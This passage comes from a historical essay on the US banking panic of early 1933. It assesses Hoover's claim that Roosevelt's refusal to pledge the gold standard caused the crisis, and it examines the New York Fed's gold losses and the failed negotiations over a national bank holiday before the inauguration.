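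Hoover's first main argument was that the banks were sound, since institutions holding more than 98 per cent of deposits eventually paid their depositors. His second was that the country had come through worse moments without a panic, including the crash of October 1929 and Britain's departure from the gold standard in September 1931. He concluded that something new must have frightened people in 1933, most obviously Roosevelt.

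The second argument is wrong about 1931. *The Great Contraction* (Friedman and Schwartz, 1965) counts 522 commercial banks that closed in October 1931 alone, as depositors hoarded currency and foreigners withdrew gold. Roosevelt was then governor of New York, and no one expected him to speak about the dollar.

The first argument is roughly right when measured by deposits, but much less convincing when measured by the number of banks. Wigmore found that only $1.2 billion in deposits were still restricted at the end of 1933, compared with the $36 billion commercial banks had held a year earlier. But more than 5,000 banks that were still operating when the national holiday began did not reopen when it ended, and Friedman and Schwartz put the number that never reopened at over 2,000. Most of these banks must have been small, but their depositors were not acting irrationally.

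Hoover claimed that worry about Roosevelt's policies drove the withdrawals and that a short statement from Roosevelt would have ended them. Even if the first claim is true, the second is false if nobody would have believed the statement. The evidence that worry about Roosevelt's policies drove withdrawals is strongest for gold.

### The run on the New York Fed's gold

Before Wigmore, most historians attributed the bank holiday to hoarding inside the United States. The published figures seemed to support them, because the loss of gold looked too small to explain closing every bank in the country. Between 1 February and 8 March the gold reserves of the whole Federal Reserve System fell by $571 million, or 18 per cent, while currency held by the public rose by about $1.8 billion.

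But those figures were weekly and covered all twelve Reserve Banks. The fall Wigmore found in the New York Fed's daily records, from $965 million on 1 February to $381 million on 4 March, was $584 million, or 61 per cent. So by 4 March New York alone had lost more than the weekly figures showed for the whole System by 8 March.

The weekly figures missed this partly because the crisis fell between two Wednesdays. The New York Fed held $711 million on Wednesday 1 March, lost $330 million by the Saturday, and regained $317 million after Roosevelt closed the banks. It held $698 million on Wednesday 8 March, so the weekly figures show a loss of only $13 million.

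The combined gold figure for the twelve Reserve Banks also hid the problem. The Richmond, St. Louis, Minneapolis, Kansas City and Dallas Reserve Banks all gained gold between 15 February and 8 March. Their gold counted in the System's total, but New York could pay it out only if they lent it. The Chicago Fed refused to help New York on 3 March, and the Federal Reserve Board did not compel any of the others to lend until 7 March.

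New York's commercial banks were in far better condition than the New York Fed. Wigmore calculated that the large banks of the New York Clearing House, the association through which they settled payments, had $5.7 billion in highly liquid assets against $5.8 billion in demand deposits and borrowings from the Federal Reserve. They could therefore keep paying their depositors. But the New York Fed had $381 million in gold left, and foreigners alone held over $600 million in the city's banks, so it could not keep paying out gold.

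Wigmore's figures can be set beside the national ones in Hoover's memoirs. The rows overlap, so they should not be added together.

| $ millions | February | First four days of March |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the New York Fed's gold reserves (Wigmore) | 254 | 330 |
| Rise in gold earmarked at the New York Fed (Wigmore) | 201 | 93 |
| Gold exports (Hoover) | 160 | 122 |
| Gold coin withdrawn from banks and the Treasury (Hoover) | over 80, in the last ten days | over 200 |
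| Rise in currency in circulation (Hoover) | 900 | over 800 |

Foreigners seem to have started the run on gold, and Americans joined it in force near the end. The rise in foreigners' earmarked gold equaled about four-fifths of the New York Fed's gold loss in February, but less than a third in the first days of March. Americans withdrew gold coin much faster in March than in late February.

Hoover's currency figures are reliable, although he had a motive to make the panic look sudden. He wrote that circulation stayed near $5.6 billion through 1932, then rose by more than $1.7 billion in about five weeks. Financial History (2023) reports that currency held by the public rose by almost $1.9 billion, from an average of $5.36 billion in the six weeks to 8 February to $7.25 billion in the week to 8 March. The May issue of the Federal Reserve Bulletin (1933) also described currency as fairly constant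 in 1932 and rising faster from February 1933 than at any previous time.

Demand for paper money also rose outside New York. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (1933) reported that its notes in circulation rose from $100 million on 15 February to $214 million on 15 March, mostly because banks in its district stocked up on cash just before the national bank holiday.

Asking for gold usually showed that people doubted the dollar, which hoarding paper money did not. Friedman and Schwartz noted that in early 1933, for the first time in the Depression, Americans asked for gold coin and gold certificates, the paper claims on gold held by the Treasury, instead of ordinary notes. This is probably the best evidence that the American public, and not only foreign bankers, had come to fear devaluation.

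### Why people expected devaluation

People had good reason to fear devaluation. In January 1933 an index of farm prices fell to half its pre-war level, and farmers were stopping foreclosure sales by force. Devaluation was expected to raise prices and so help anyone who owed a fixed sum. That month Senator Tom Connally of Texas tried to add devaluation to a banking bill. The Senate rejected the proposal by 56 to 18, but only after what the *New York Times* considered the Senate's most serious debate in a long time. The Committee for the Nation, a lobby of businessmen and farm leaders, circulated a report to legislators recommending devaluation. Henry Wallace, one of its executives and Roosevelt's future Secretary of Agriculture, said on 31 January that the "smart thing" would be to leave the gold standard and go a little further than England had.

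Roosevelt did little to discourage this talk. In January, amid considerable publicity, he met advocates of devaluation in Georgia, chiefly George Warren, a Cornell professor who argued that raising the price of gold would raise other prices. Roosevelt also told an emissary of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst that falling prices might force an inflation of the currency, perhaps through silver or by "decreasing the amount of gold in the dollar". He had not decided how to do it. By mid-January, Wigmore recounts, the New York Fed was circulating a confidential memorandum on the effects of a devaluation.

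Carter Glass's refusal to become Treasury secretary gave investors firmer evidence than rumour about Roosevelt's plans for the dollar. Glass wanted a commitment that Roosevelt would not devalue, and asked for it through Harrison of the New York Fed. Woodin told Harrison bluntly that Roosevelt would not give it. After talking to Roosevelt, Woodin added that Glass could not make such a promise either, even if he took the job. The *New York Times* reported that Glass had refused because he was uncertain how far the new administration would support his views on currency and banking, and other papers carried similar stories.

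Within days, a committee of leading bankers that advised the Federal Reserve sent a member to ask Roosevelt to repeat his campaign promise on gold. The member came away convinced that devaluation was coming. Hoover knew of two committee members who then telephoned their friends, and he assumed that most of the committee had done the same. So by 21 February the people with the most money to move had good reason to think Roosevelt had declined to answer a direct question about gold.

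But Hoover's side had also helped spread the fear of devaluation. He recalled that Republicans had "repeatedly charged" during the campaign that Roosevelt would tamper with the gold standard. In February Hoover, his Treasury Under-Secretary Arthur Ballantine and several bankers made prominent speeches against devaluation. They meant to pressure Roosevelt, but the public also learned from each speech that devaluation was possible. Ballantine and Mills had even worked out their own plan to devalue, according to Wigmore, although Mills had publicly attacked the idea on 31 January.

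The fear showed up most clearly in Paris, the main market for selling dollars. The Guaranty Trust, a New York bank, was buying up dollars there for the Bank of France, which did not want the franc to rise too far. The operation worked like this:

1. The Guaranty Trust borrowed francs from the Bank of France and used them to buy dollars, for delivery in two days.
2. Before those dollars arrived, it borrowed from the New York Fed and bought gold with the loan.
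3. It sold the gold to the Bank of France, which cleared its debt in francs.

The scheme held up the dollar's price in Paris by draining gold from New York. By 3 March more people were selling dollars than the Guaranty Trust could handle. The bank proposed that ten banks share a $150 million commitment, but no other bank would join and the New York Fed did not help. The Guaranty Trust then withdrew, and the dollar floated in Paris, with no buyer holding it near its gold value. That day the pound reached $3.47, up from $3.28 in December. J. P. Morgan's Paris house told New York that most people thought it "merely a matter of time before the dollar goes off the gold standard".

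### The banks' own troubles

None of this explains why so many American banks were already in trouble. Failures picked up again in the last quarter of 1932, mostly in the Midwest and Far West, and Nevada closed its banks a week before the election. Hoover blamed the election for reversing the recovery, and the timing fits the national figures fairly well. But Roosevelt's silence as president-elect cannot have caused the Nevada closure.

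Friedman and Schwartz put more weight on the banks' lack of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. Three years of falling prices had used up much of it. Official figures overstated what was left, because regulators let banks value many bonds above their market price. A bank with so little capital could fail after a fairly small withdrawal, whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

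The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) was supposed to help troubled banks, but the publication of its loans made them afraid to apply. A law of July 1932 required the RFC to report its loans to Congress every month. In August Speaker Garner had the reports made public, and in January 1933 the House also released the names of earlier borrowers. Democrats defended publication as a safeguard against favouritism, but depositors assumed, usually correctly, that the banks listed were weak, and often started runs on them.

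According to Hoover, the RFC informed him late in January that sixty-two banks, with $70 million in deposits, had closed after publication of the lists led to runs. By the end of February the total had reached $200 million. He also reported that in January and February together, the deposits of banks that closed exceeded those of banks that reopened by $260 million. The two measures differ slightly, but if both are roughly right, the lists account for a large share of the banks that failed before March. That is hard to reconcile with his view that ten words about gold would have been enough. Roosevelt bears some responsibility for the lists, since he reportedly opposed the bill to stop them, but this was a separate issue from the dollar.

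Roosevelt's silence explains the Detroit crisis even less well. The banks there were losing up to $3 million a week in January, and the Union Guardian Trust Company could not survive without another RFC loan. The rescue plan required Henry Ford to subordinate $7.5 million of his company's deposits, so that the RFC would be repaid first. According to Awalt, Ballantine and the Secretary of Commerce, Roy Chapin, went to Ford's office on 13 February to persuade him, but he refused. Ford also said he would withdraw $25 million from the First National Bank of Detroit if the trust company did not open the next morning. He thought that a crash had to come, and that it might be a good thing if everybody had to get to work a little sooner.

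Awalt decided he could not let the city's two large national banks open and pay Ford ahead of everyone else. At about 1 a.m. the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state.

Hoover remembered Ford as having agreed to subordinate the deposits, perhaps because Ford's son Edsel had agreed at first. Hoover blamed James Couzens, a Michigan senator and an estranged former partner of Ford's, for scaring the RFC away from a bigger loan, and wrote that with Couzens's cooperation the RFC could have prevented the collapse. By Hoover's account, the closure that began the final panic depended on a quarrel among rich men in Detroit who were not waiting for Roosevelt to speak about gold.

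The state holidays then spread the trouble. When a governor closed or restricted his state's banks, those banks called in the money they kept with banks elsewhere. In February, banks in the interior withdrew $760 million from New York City's banks, according to Friedman and Schwartz. The New York banks sold government bonds and borrowed from the New York Fed to pay them. The encyclopedia entry *Banking Panics (1930–1933)* blames panicking state officials above all for turning local difficulties into a national collapse. It says the gold drain only "allegedly" threatened the dollar's convertibility, but Wigmore's daily figures make that doubt hard to accept.

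The bank holidays frightened depositors as well as bankers. An essay by the economist George Selgin for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the historian Robert Lynn Fuller's finding that the public stayed mostly calm after Michigan closed its banks. Bankers and governors were alarmed first. Depositors then had good reason to withdraw their money quickly, even from a bank they trusted, because their own governor might close it next. Crowds lined up at the Howard Savings Institution in Newark on 2 March because they expected New Jersey to declare a holiday, as it did two days later.

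Fear of state bank holidays is difficult to separate statistically from fear of devaluation. Selgin cites a study of individual bank failures by Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason, who found that the crisis of early 1933 was the only one of the Depression in which a nationwide panic seems to have played an important part, beyond what the condition of the banks would predict. They thought this panic might reflect fear of devaluation. Selgin replies that it might also reflect fear of state holidays, which they did not consider. Hoover was probably right that more than bad loans caused the 1933 crisis, but he was too quick to assume that the other cause was Roosevelt.

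The Federal Reserve could have done more about the demand for cash. Friedman and Schwartz argue that it should have bought government bonds on a large scale, which would have given banks new reserves and spared them from having to sell their own bonds in a falling market. Instead, it raised its lending rates in February, and by the time of the national bank holiday it held only $30 million more in government securities than at the end of December. On 22 February Hoover asked the Board whether it wanted any new measures or powers. The Board replied three days later that it had nothing to propose "at the moment".

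But bond purchases could not have solved the gold problem. Banks with more reserves could have paid out more paper money, but customers who expected devaluation would have used it to buy gold. The Fed also had to hold gold against new notes. The purchases would probably have saved some banks in the interior but left the New York Fed no better off.

### Why did the gold come back?

The strongest argument against Hoover's claim comes from what happened after he left office. Roosevelt's proclamation of 6 March stopped banks from paying out gold, and devaluation became more likely than ever. If people had withdrawn gold because they feared devaluation, they should have kept it, but they brought it back. In *Panic and confidence* (2024), the historian Eric Rauchway uses Wigmore's own data to make this argument against him. The New York Fed's reserves rose most steeply between the inauguration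 and Roosevelt's first radio talk on 12 March, and much of the gold came back before 5 April, when Roosevelt ordered people to surrender it.

In those days Roosevelt was telling reporters, off the record, that the country was moving to a "managed currency" and that this should be permanent. Rauchway concludes that the first steps towards devaluation helped to restore confidence, even though devaluation was what people had supposedly feared.

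The New York figures support this less than they seem to. The largest jump came between 7 and 8 March, when the New York Reserve Bank's gold rose by $281 million. On 7 March the Federal Reserve Board had finally made five other Reserve Banks lend New York $245 million. Most of the jump was therefore probably gold moving between Reserve Banks rather than hoarders returning it.

National figures are better evidence for Rauchway's case. *Review of the Month* (1933), in the April *Federal Reserve Bulletin*, put the money returned to the Reserve Banks between 4 March and 5 April at $1,225 million, including $645 million in gold coin and gold certificates.

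But Selgin's Cato Institute essay suggests that people returned their gold to avoid public exposure. On 8 March the Federal Reserve Board announced that it had lists of people who had recently withdrawn gold and would give their names to the press if they did not bring it back. Long lines formed at the Reserve Banks the next day, and $200 million in gold came in on the Friday alone. People who still expected devaluation might well have given up a likely profit to avoid being called unpatriotic in the newspapers. So the return of the gold does not show that the people who withdrew it had never feared devaluation.

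The lists covered only people who had taken gold, so the threat does not explain why another $580 million came back in other kinds of money. This part of the return looks more like renewed trust in the banks. Silber, an economist at New York University, credits the bank holiday and the Emergency Banking Act, which he thinks amounted to a government guarantee of deposits in reopened banks. Selgin thinks many depositors needed no guarantee, because they had always trusted their banks and had only feared losing access to their money. On either view, paper money came back because the banks were open and seemed likely to stay open, though Roosevelt had promised nothing about gold.

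Foreigners, by contrast, did not have to worry about being named in American newspapers, and they kept about 95 per cent of their earmarked gold. They had $391 million at the New York Fed on 4 March and, by Wigmore's figures, still had $371 million there at the end of the month.

There were probably two overlapping runs. Foreigners and better-informed Americans were getting out of the dollar because they expected Roosevelt to devalue it. A much larger number of depositors wanted cash because banks were failing or governors were closing them. Hoover's explanation fits the first group well but the second poorly.

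### Would a pledge have worked?

Roosevelt's silence made the first run worse. Friedman and Schwartz wrote that the devaluation rumours gained credence when he would not deny them. But they regarded the rumours as only one part of a wider uncertainty, which did so much harm because years of failures had left the banks weak. Some of Roosevelt's supporters thought he could still stop the panic, including Melvin Traylor, a Chicago banker, who told a Senate committee in February that only a declaration against devaluation would prevent a general panic.

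The declaration, however, would probably have been false. Rauchway argues in an earlier essay, *Roosevelt's money policy, 1933-1934* (2015), that Roosevelt took the country off gold with the bank holiday and never meant to go back. By one account, he gleefully announced "We are now off the gold standard" as he signed the proclamation. It is less certain that he had already decided in January or February, when he was telling visitors that he had not settled on a method. But he clearly wanted to keep the option of leaving gold, and devaluation later brought economic benefits. A pledge to stay on gold would have forced him to give up those benefits or break his word within weeks.

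Speculators would have been especially hard to convince. Hoover pointed out that buying foreign currency took little money up front and carried little risk, and that $1 million put into pounds was worth $1.4 million less than a year later. Suppose a speculator expected to gain 40 per cent if Roosevelt devalued, and to lose 2 per cent in costs if he did not. The bet would be worth making, on average, as long as the chance of devaluation was more than about 5 per cent:

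0.40 × *p* > 0.02 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 0.048.

The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the lopsidedness is real. A pledge that persuaded most people would still have left plenty of reason to sell dollars, so it would have had to be almost completely convincing. But Roosevelt had already made the same promise in November, his advisers were openly discussing how to break it, and he had let Glass go rather than repeat it in private.

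The *New York Times* recalled in January 1933 that Grover Cleveland had calmed the markets before both of his inaugurations, in 1885 and 1893, by promising to defend gold. But the 1893 precedent is not very encouraging, since American banks had to restrict payments later that year anyway.

A pledge from Roosevelt could still have had a large effect if foreigners had believed it. Awalt estimated that the New York Fed was about $250 million short of its required reserves at the close of business on 3 March. Earmarked gold had risen by $294 million since 1 February. Without that rise, the bank would have been $190 million to $294 million better off. The lower figure allows for the gold it would have needed to hold against commercial banks' deposits that would also have stayed there. Some of the gold that went abroad would have stayed as well. A convincing pledge early in the year might therefore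 have kept the New York Fed above its legal minimum until Roosevelt took office.

A reassurance from Roosevelt about gold would have done much less for the people who were hoarding paper money. Hoover explained that many of them had believed Roosevelt's campaign speech about gold, and kept notes at home because they were sure they could exchange them for gold later. These people already had the reassurance that Hoover wanted Roosevelt to give. Another statement about gold would not have opened a bank in Michigan, or stopped a depositor in Newark from worrying about what the governor of New Jersey might do. Ending the publication of RFC loans would have helped some banks, and Roosevelt could have asked for that without saying anything about the dollar.

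Wigmore makes the best case that the gold run mattered, but he does not claim that it caused the whole crisis. He thinks the bank holiday would have been "less comprehensive" without it. New York's banks might have opened on the morning of 4 March, but many banks elsewhere in the country would still have been shut.

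## What happened in the last three days before the inauguration?

New York's governor closed his state's banks before dawn on 4 March, a few hours before Roosevelt took office. For two nights, Hoover's officials, Roosevelt's advisers and the Federal Reserve Board had tried to arrange one order for the whole country instead. The two sides came close to agreeing on the first night.

Much of what is known about the private discussions comes from Awalt, who as acting Comptroller moved between the Treasury and the Board's meetings. He wrote his account in 1958, twenty-five years later, and got some dates wrong, but the Board's minutes and several letters from those days support him on the main points.

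### Hoover's letters to the Board

On 22 February Hoover wrote to the Federal Reserve Board, hoping its backing would persuade Roosevelt or Congress to act. He asked whether the banking situation had become a public danger, whether the Federal Reserve could protect the public, and what further powers it needed.

In its reply of 25 February, the Federal Reserve Board (1933) proposed nothing new and supported only Senator Couzens's resolution on the Comptroller's powers, which Congress passed that day. The reply also suggests how little the members knew. They had no definite figures for the capital leaving the country, but thought it "a relatively small item so far". Yet according to Wigmore, the gold that foreigners had earmarked in New York roughly tripled during February.

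In his memoirs Hoover makes the Board's letter look more timid than it was. The Board had written that it must weigh whether each proposal would "accomplish the results sought" or would make things worse. Hoover quotes only the second half of that sentence, without marking the cut, and leaves out the resolution. But his complaint is fair, because he had asked for ideas and the Board offered none of its own.

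On 28 February, Hoover gave the Federal Reserve Board three choices: recommend a federal guarantee of deposits, recommend clearing-house arrangements in the worst-hit areas, or let the situation "drift along" under whatever rules states and towns were improvising.

Hoover and Mills had proposed that the government guarantee each bank's deposits only up to the value of the bank's assets. If the assets were worth 80 per cent of the deposits, depositors could count on 80 cents in the dollar, and their claim to the rest would be frozen until the bank had reorganized. Hoover believed this would have kept every bank open.

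It depended on knowing what the assets were worth, and Hoover expected "a quick inspection" to settle that. Awalt, whose office supervised the national banks, was less confident. Examiners visited most national banks twice a year, and conditions had changed a great deal since their last visits. Federal officials had no reliable information about many of the state banks.

Clearing-house certificates were an older device. In the panic of 1907, banks had used certificates from their local clearing house to settle debts to one another, which saved cash for depositors. Awalt had argued during the Michigan crisis that this would not work in 1933, because the trouble in 1907 had been a shortage of money, but now the banks' assets were in doubt. Many towns also had no clearing house. If banks had to use certificates, he wanted to limit them according to each bank's assets, with perhaps 80 per cent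 for one bank and 60 per cent for another, which was close to the principle of Hoover's guarantee.

The Board answered on 2 March that it was not prepared to recommend a guarantee, did not consider certificates feasible or desirable, and had no other measure to propose.

By then Harrison, at the New York Fed, wanted a national bank holiday. He had told Mills and Meyer on 1 March that he would "no longer take responsibility" for running the bank with less gold than the law required, as Jabaily recounts. The Board was reluctantly considering suspending the requirement for thirty days. Harrison replied that a suspension would not stop people from taking gold, and that only a holiday would give the country time to calm down and Congress time to pass new laws. When Mills and Meyer suggested that he ask Governor Lehman to close New York's banks instead, he refused, partly because banks in the rest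 of the country could not function without New York.

### The night of 2 March

Hoover's third letter reached Meyer's office during the dinner hour on Thursday 2 March. Adolph Miller, a Board member who shared Hoover's views, had asked for it so he could present it at that evening's meeting. In it Hoover asked whether he should use the Trading with the Enemy Act to limit "the use of coin and currency to necessary purposes". If the members thought so, he wanted a draft proclamation he could issue before the banks opened on Friday. He also asked them to reconsider the guarantee.

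This time the Board made a recommendation, but it went well beyond what Hoover had suggested. The Federal Reserve Board (1933) minutes for that evening record the members' unanimous view that the banks should close on Friday, Saturday and Monday, on the understanding that Congress would meet on Monday and pass emergency legislation by Tuesday.

They had not all held that position at first. Awalt recalled that Miller and another member, Charles Hamlin, thought forbidding withdrawals for hoarding would be enough. Mills and Meyer replied that many banks were already effectively closed and that the drain on the others would probably be disastrous. They expected Friday to be worse, because New York's savings banks were about to require sixty days' notice for withdrawals.

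Hoover wrote in his memoirs that the majority "again declined to have any part" in his proposal. That is true of the limited order he had in mind, but he did not mention that a holiday was recommended at the same meeting.

At 11.10 p.m. Mills read the plan to Woodin over the telephone while the others listened. Awalt, who had come in shortly before, understood that Mills was speaking for Hoover. Awalt recalled that Hoover would declare a three-day holiday if Roosevelt agreed to call Congress into session on the Monday. Officials had already prepared some of the legislation and could draft the rest while the banks were closed. Mills said Hoover could not act without Roosevelt's assurance, because a holiday with no legislation to follow "might be fatal".

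Awalt gives the three days as 3, 4 and 5 March and says Congress was to meet on "Monday, March 5", but 5 March was a Sunday. The minutes list Friday, Saturday and Monday, which were 3, 4 and 6 March, so Mills must have proposed those dates.

Roosevelt's answer came back through intermediaries. Mills talked to Woodin, who called Roosevelt at the Mayflower Hotel in Washington and then called Mills back, and Mills conferred with Hoover. Awalt blamed the delay on distance because he believed Woodin was in New York that night.

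He may have been wrong about that too. According to Time's *The Presidency*, a news report from the same month, Woodin sat beside Roosevelt on the trip to Washington. When Roosevelt reached his suite at the Mayflower, slips of paper reporting bank holidays in Idaho and Oregon were already piling up. If Woodin stayed in Washington that night, Hoover and Roosevelt were negotiating through two go-betweens while all four men were in the same city.

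Roosevelt suggested that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday, when Hoover's term ended. Roosevelt would then take responsibility for whatever came next. Mills refused. At 2 a.m. he tried to telephone Hoover, who had gone to bed, and the meeting ended.

| | Hoover's offer, through Mills | Roosevelt's offer, through Woodin |
|---|---|---|
| Banks close | Friday 3 March | Friday 3 March |
| Hoover's order covers | Friday, Saturday and Monday | Friday, and Saturday until noon |
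| Roosevelt's part before noon on Saturday | Agree to call Congress for Monday | None |
| Roosevelt's part after noon on Saturday | Call Congress | Decide what to do next |

Under either offer, no bank would have opened on Friday or on Saturday morning. Roosevelt would have become president at noon on Saturday and could then have continued, changed or cancelled Hoover's order. So although Hoover's holiday was nominally longer, he could not have kept the banks closed on Monday against Roosevelt's wishes. The practical difference between the offers was whether Roosevelt would promise on Thursday night to call Congress for Monday.

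Even on that point, their positions were close. The day before, Roosevelt had written to Hoover that he was inclined to agree on the need for a very early special session. There was a reasonable practical objection to Monday. Roosevelt could not legally summon Congress until noon on Saturday, so members would have had less than two days' notice to pass a law that officials had not finished writing. But Awalt does not record Roosevelt proposing a later day, or Mills offering one.

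### Did Hoover really offer a holiday?

Hoover's memoirs contradict Awalt on the central point. Hoover wrote that several people, including most of the Board, pressed him to declare a national holiday, and that he refused because banks with more than 80 per cent of the country's deposits were still meeting every demand. By his account, up to 11 p.m. on 3 March he proposed to Roosevelt only an executive order limiting withdrawals and foreign exchange dealings. He thought the order would have kept nearly all the banks open until the panic subsided.

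The letter of 2 March partly supports him. Its only question is about restricting the use of cash, which was evidently the course he preferred.

But Hoover seems to have been willing to accept a holiday as well. Awalt heard Mills present one as Hoover's position. The Board's minutes describe the holiday as the Board's plan and never state that Hoover had approved it, but they do record that Mills spoke to Hoover by telephone that evening before he put the plan to Woodin. Mills was one of Hoover's closest allies, and it is hard to believe that he would have offered Roosevelt's side something Hoover had just ruled out.

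In Jabaily's account, Hoover refused to see Mills and Meyer, who were "blocked at the White House door". If relations were that bad, Mills might have been acting on his own. But this version comes from a 1982 book, and it fits poorly with the telephone call in the minutes and with Hoover's memoirs, in which Mills supports him throughout.

The best evidence against the memoirs is a letter Hoover wrote to Meyer on 4 March, preserved as The White House (1933). The Board had urged him during the night to issue a proclamation, and he explained that he had not done so because Roosevelt did not want it, the Attorney General thought the legal authority inadequate unless the new administration supported it, and the governors of New York and Illinois were ready to act. The letter does not include two arguments that appeared later, namely that a holiday was unnecessary because most banks were still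 paying and that he had a better order of his own.

Awalt's version is therefore more likely to be right. Hoover preferred to limit withdrawals, but he was prepared to close the banks for a few days if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session. His memoirs mention the preference but omit that he would have accepted a closure.

### Friday's gold losses

There was no national order to close the banks, so every bank that was still able to open did so on Friday 3 March. Awalt called it "the day of the big gold rush". The New York Fed lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency.

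Other figures support his estimate for gold. Wigmore's daily records show that New York's gold fell by $330 million between 1 March and the close of business on 3 March. Time reported that the Reserve Banks had lost a record $116 million in one day, mostly because foreigners withdrew their balances. If that day was Thursday, and nearly all the gold came from New York, Friday's loss there was about $214 million.

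At that rate, the $381 million New York had left would have lasted less than two more days. On Sunday 5 March, Carter Glass asked Harrison why the bank had not kept paying, since that was what reserves were for. Harrison answered that if New York had opened on Saturday and Monday, it might have lost "every dollar of our reserve".

His directors had already faced this on Friday afternoon, when their officers told them that the bank could not keep paying out gold and currency much longer at the current rate. George Davison, who ran a large New York bank and chaired the Clearing House, told them that to go on paying would be "the courageous and probably the legal thing to do", but added that, judging by the day's figures, the country was already off the gold standard, officially or not. The directors asked the Board to urge Hoover to declare a national bank holiday. They also resolved to stop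 paying gold on their own authority if they got neither a holiday nor new legislation.

### Chicago refuses to help

The Federal Reserve System still had about $3 billion in gold, most of it outside New York. One Reserve Bank could get gold from another by selling it government securities or borrowing against them. On Friday the New York Fed asked the Chicago Fed to take $100 million of securities in this way, and the Chicago Fed refused.

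Chicago's commercial bankers had expected the request. According to Awalt, they thought any gold sent to New York might then leave the country. To prevent the transfer, they ordered about $100 million in gold from the Chicago Fed for their own banks. Walter Wyatt, the Board's lawyer, remembered that some of them threatened to withdraw all their deposits from the Chicago Fed in gold the next morning, which would have amounted to a run on their own Reserve Bank. Awalt recalled "harsh words and ruffled feelings".

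The $100 million would not have rescued the New York Reserve Bank, which was losing that much in half a day and ended Friday about $250 million short of its legal reserve. A larger loan from several Reserve Banks might have covered the shortfall, but on Saturday the Board declined to use its power to order one. On 7 March it made other Reserve Banks lend $245 million, almost exactly what New York had lacked on Friday night.

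On 3 March the lenders had reason to worry that their gold would go straight to Europe. A loan would have let New York keep paying for perhaps another day and left the lender with less gold to meet the demands it faced. By 7 March the national holiday had stopped gold payments, which removed that worry.

### Tea, telephone calls and a late letter

Woodin was at the Treasury on Friday, and Moley joined him in Mills's office. The staff prepared two documents for that night, a bank holiday proclamation for Hoover to sign and a joint resolution in case Congress was willing to act before its term ended.

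Hoover had already invited the Democratic Senate leaders Robinson and Glass to the White House and suggested that they ask Roosevelt to approve an order under the wartime law, or any other useful step. By his account, they told him that nothing could be done without Roosevelt's approval, which Roosevelt would not give. The joint resolution died when the Senate adjourned on Friday night.

That afternoon the Roosevelts paid the customary call on the Hoovers at the White House, and they discussed the banks over tea. In a much-repeated anecdote, Hoover asked Roosevelt to join him in closing them, and Roosevelt answered, "Like hell I will." The line is usually traced to Eleanor Roosevelt's later retelling, so it rests on one person's memory of a private conversation. Neither Awalt nor Hoover repeats it, although Hoover carefully recorded Roosevelt's other refusals. The refusal fits Roosevelt's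 position that Hoover could close the banks but should do it alone, though the exact words are much less certain.

Roosevelt spent the evening at the Mayflower discussing the banks with Woodin, Jesse Jones of the RFC and Cordell Hull, the future Secretary of State. Woodin was also a composer, and the National Symphony Orchestra was playing his "On the Prairie" that night. Time reported that he had taken a box and invited guests, but he missed the performance.

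Hoover telephoned Roosevelt twice that night, according to *The Banking Crisis*, a short account of Hoover's last days in office. The important call came at about 11 p.m., with Glass in the room beside Roosevelt. Accounts of Roosevelt's answer differ. In his letter to Meyer a few hours later, Hoover wrote that Roosevelt "did not wish such a proclamation issued". *The Banking Crisis* says Roosevelt replied that the governors were free to do what they wished. Awalt, who was not on the line, understood that Roosevelt thought Hoover had ample authority to act but would make no commitments himself before noon on Saturday.

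Hoover's letter is the earliest of these accounts, but he was defending himself in it, and he could easily have described Roosevelt's refusal to endorse a proclamation as a wish that there be none. Roosevelt had, after all, suggested on Thursday that Hoover close the banks. Roosevelt may also have changed his mind. With thirteen hours of Hoover's term left, a national order would have covered only Saturday morning before Roosevelt had to manage it.

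According to a passage Hoover quotes from Glass's authorized biography, Roosevelt told Glass that evening that he intended to close the banks under the wartime law. Glass protested that Roosevelt would have no authority to do so. "Nevertheless," Roosevelt replied, "I am going to issue such a proclamation." Hoover thought this made the refusal inexcusable, because if Roosevelt believed the law was good enough to use on Monday, he could have approved its use on Friday.

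Joslin's diary entry for 3 March describes Hoover as "angry and depressed". According to the National Archives, it ends with Hoover's remark, "We are at the end of our string."

The Board had been meeting since about 10 p.m. when it wrote to Hoover that it was essential for him to act. Awalt remembered the letter arriving at about 2 a.m. Hoover recorded the time as 1:30 a.m. in a note he wrote the same day, so he is probably right. The letter made Hoover furious. He replied that the Board had known of Roosevelt's refusal, the Attorney General's opinion and the governors' plans before it sent the letter. He was "at a loss to understand" why it had written to him in the last hours of his administration, and he called the letter "neither justified nor necessary".

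Hoover had a point about the timing. Mills had already told the Board that there was no chance of a national proclamation, so its members can hardly have expected a letter delivered in the middle of the night to change Hoover's mind. The letter did put on record that they had asked him to act. He had asked them for advice a week earlier, and they had given him nothing he could use.

### Nobody wants to ask the governors

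Mills told the Board that the only option left was to persuade governors to close the banks, especially in the states that had Reserve Banks. Meyer and his staff had a few hours to do it before the banks opened on Saturday.

They soon found that the governors were waiting too. Awalt recalled that the governor of Illinois would not act unless New York acted first. Lehman at first refused to close New York's banks because no responsible authority in the state had asked him to.

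In New York, nobody wanted to be the one to request a bank closure. The large commercial banks were in good condition and did not want the public to think otherwise. On Friday they had told Lehman that they preferred to "stay open and take their beating" and would not request a closure. Davison tried to persuade Broderick, the state's superintendent of banks, to request one on his own initiative. According to Broderick's record, quoted by Wigmore, Davison wanted to "save the prestige" of the Clearing House banks and the New York Fed. Broderick refused and insisted that the Clearing House and the New York Fed make a joint request.

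Lehman wanted a formal request from someone in New York, but Harrison could not easily make one because Meyer was urging the Reserve Banks not to ask for state holidays. Wyatt recalled that Meyer did not want newspapers to report that the Federal Reserve had asked governors to close the banks. Yet Meyer and his staff spent the night doing almost exactly that by telephone. Meyer may have thought private calls were safer than a formal request.

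On Wednesday, Harrison had opposed a state bank holiday because it would leave the New York Fed paying gold to foreigners. By Friday night he had no other way to stop the losses, so he gave way first and joined in asking Lehman for a holiday. The Clearing House banks also agreed, on condition that the record showed they had neither sought the holiday nor directly requested it. Wigmore concludes that the New York Fed was the one that really needed the closure.

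Lehman then ordered New York's banks to close, and Illinois closed its banks too. *The Banking Crisis* puts both orders a little after 1 a.m., but they may have come later, since Awalt wrote that Meyer and most of his staff were still at work at 4 a.m.

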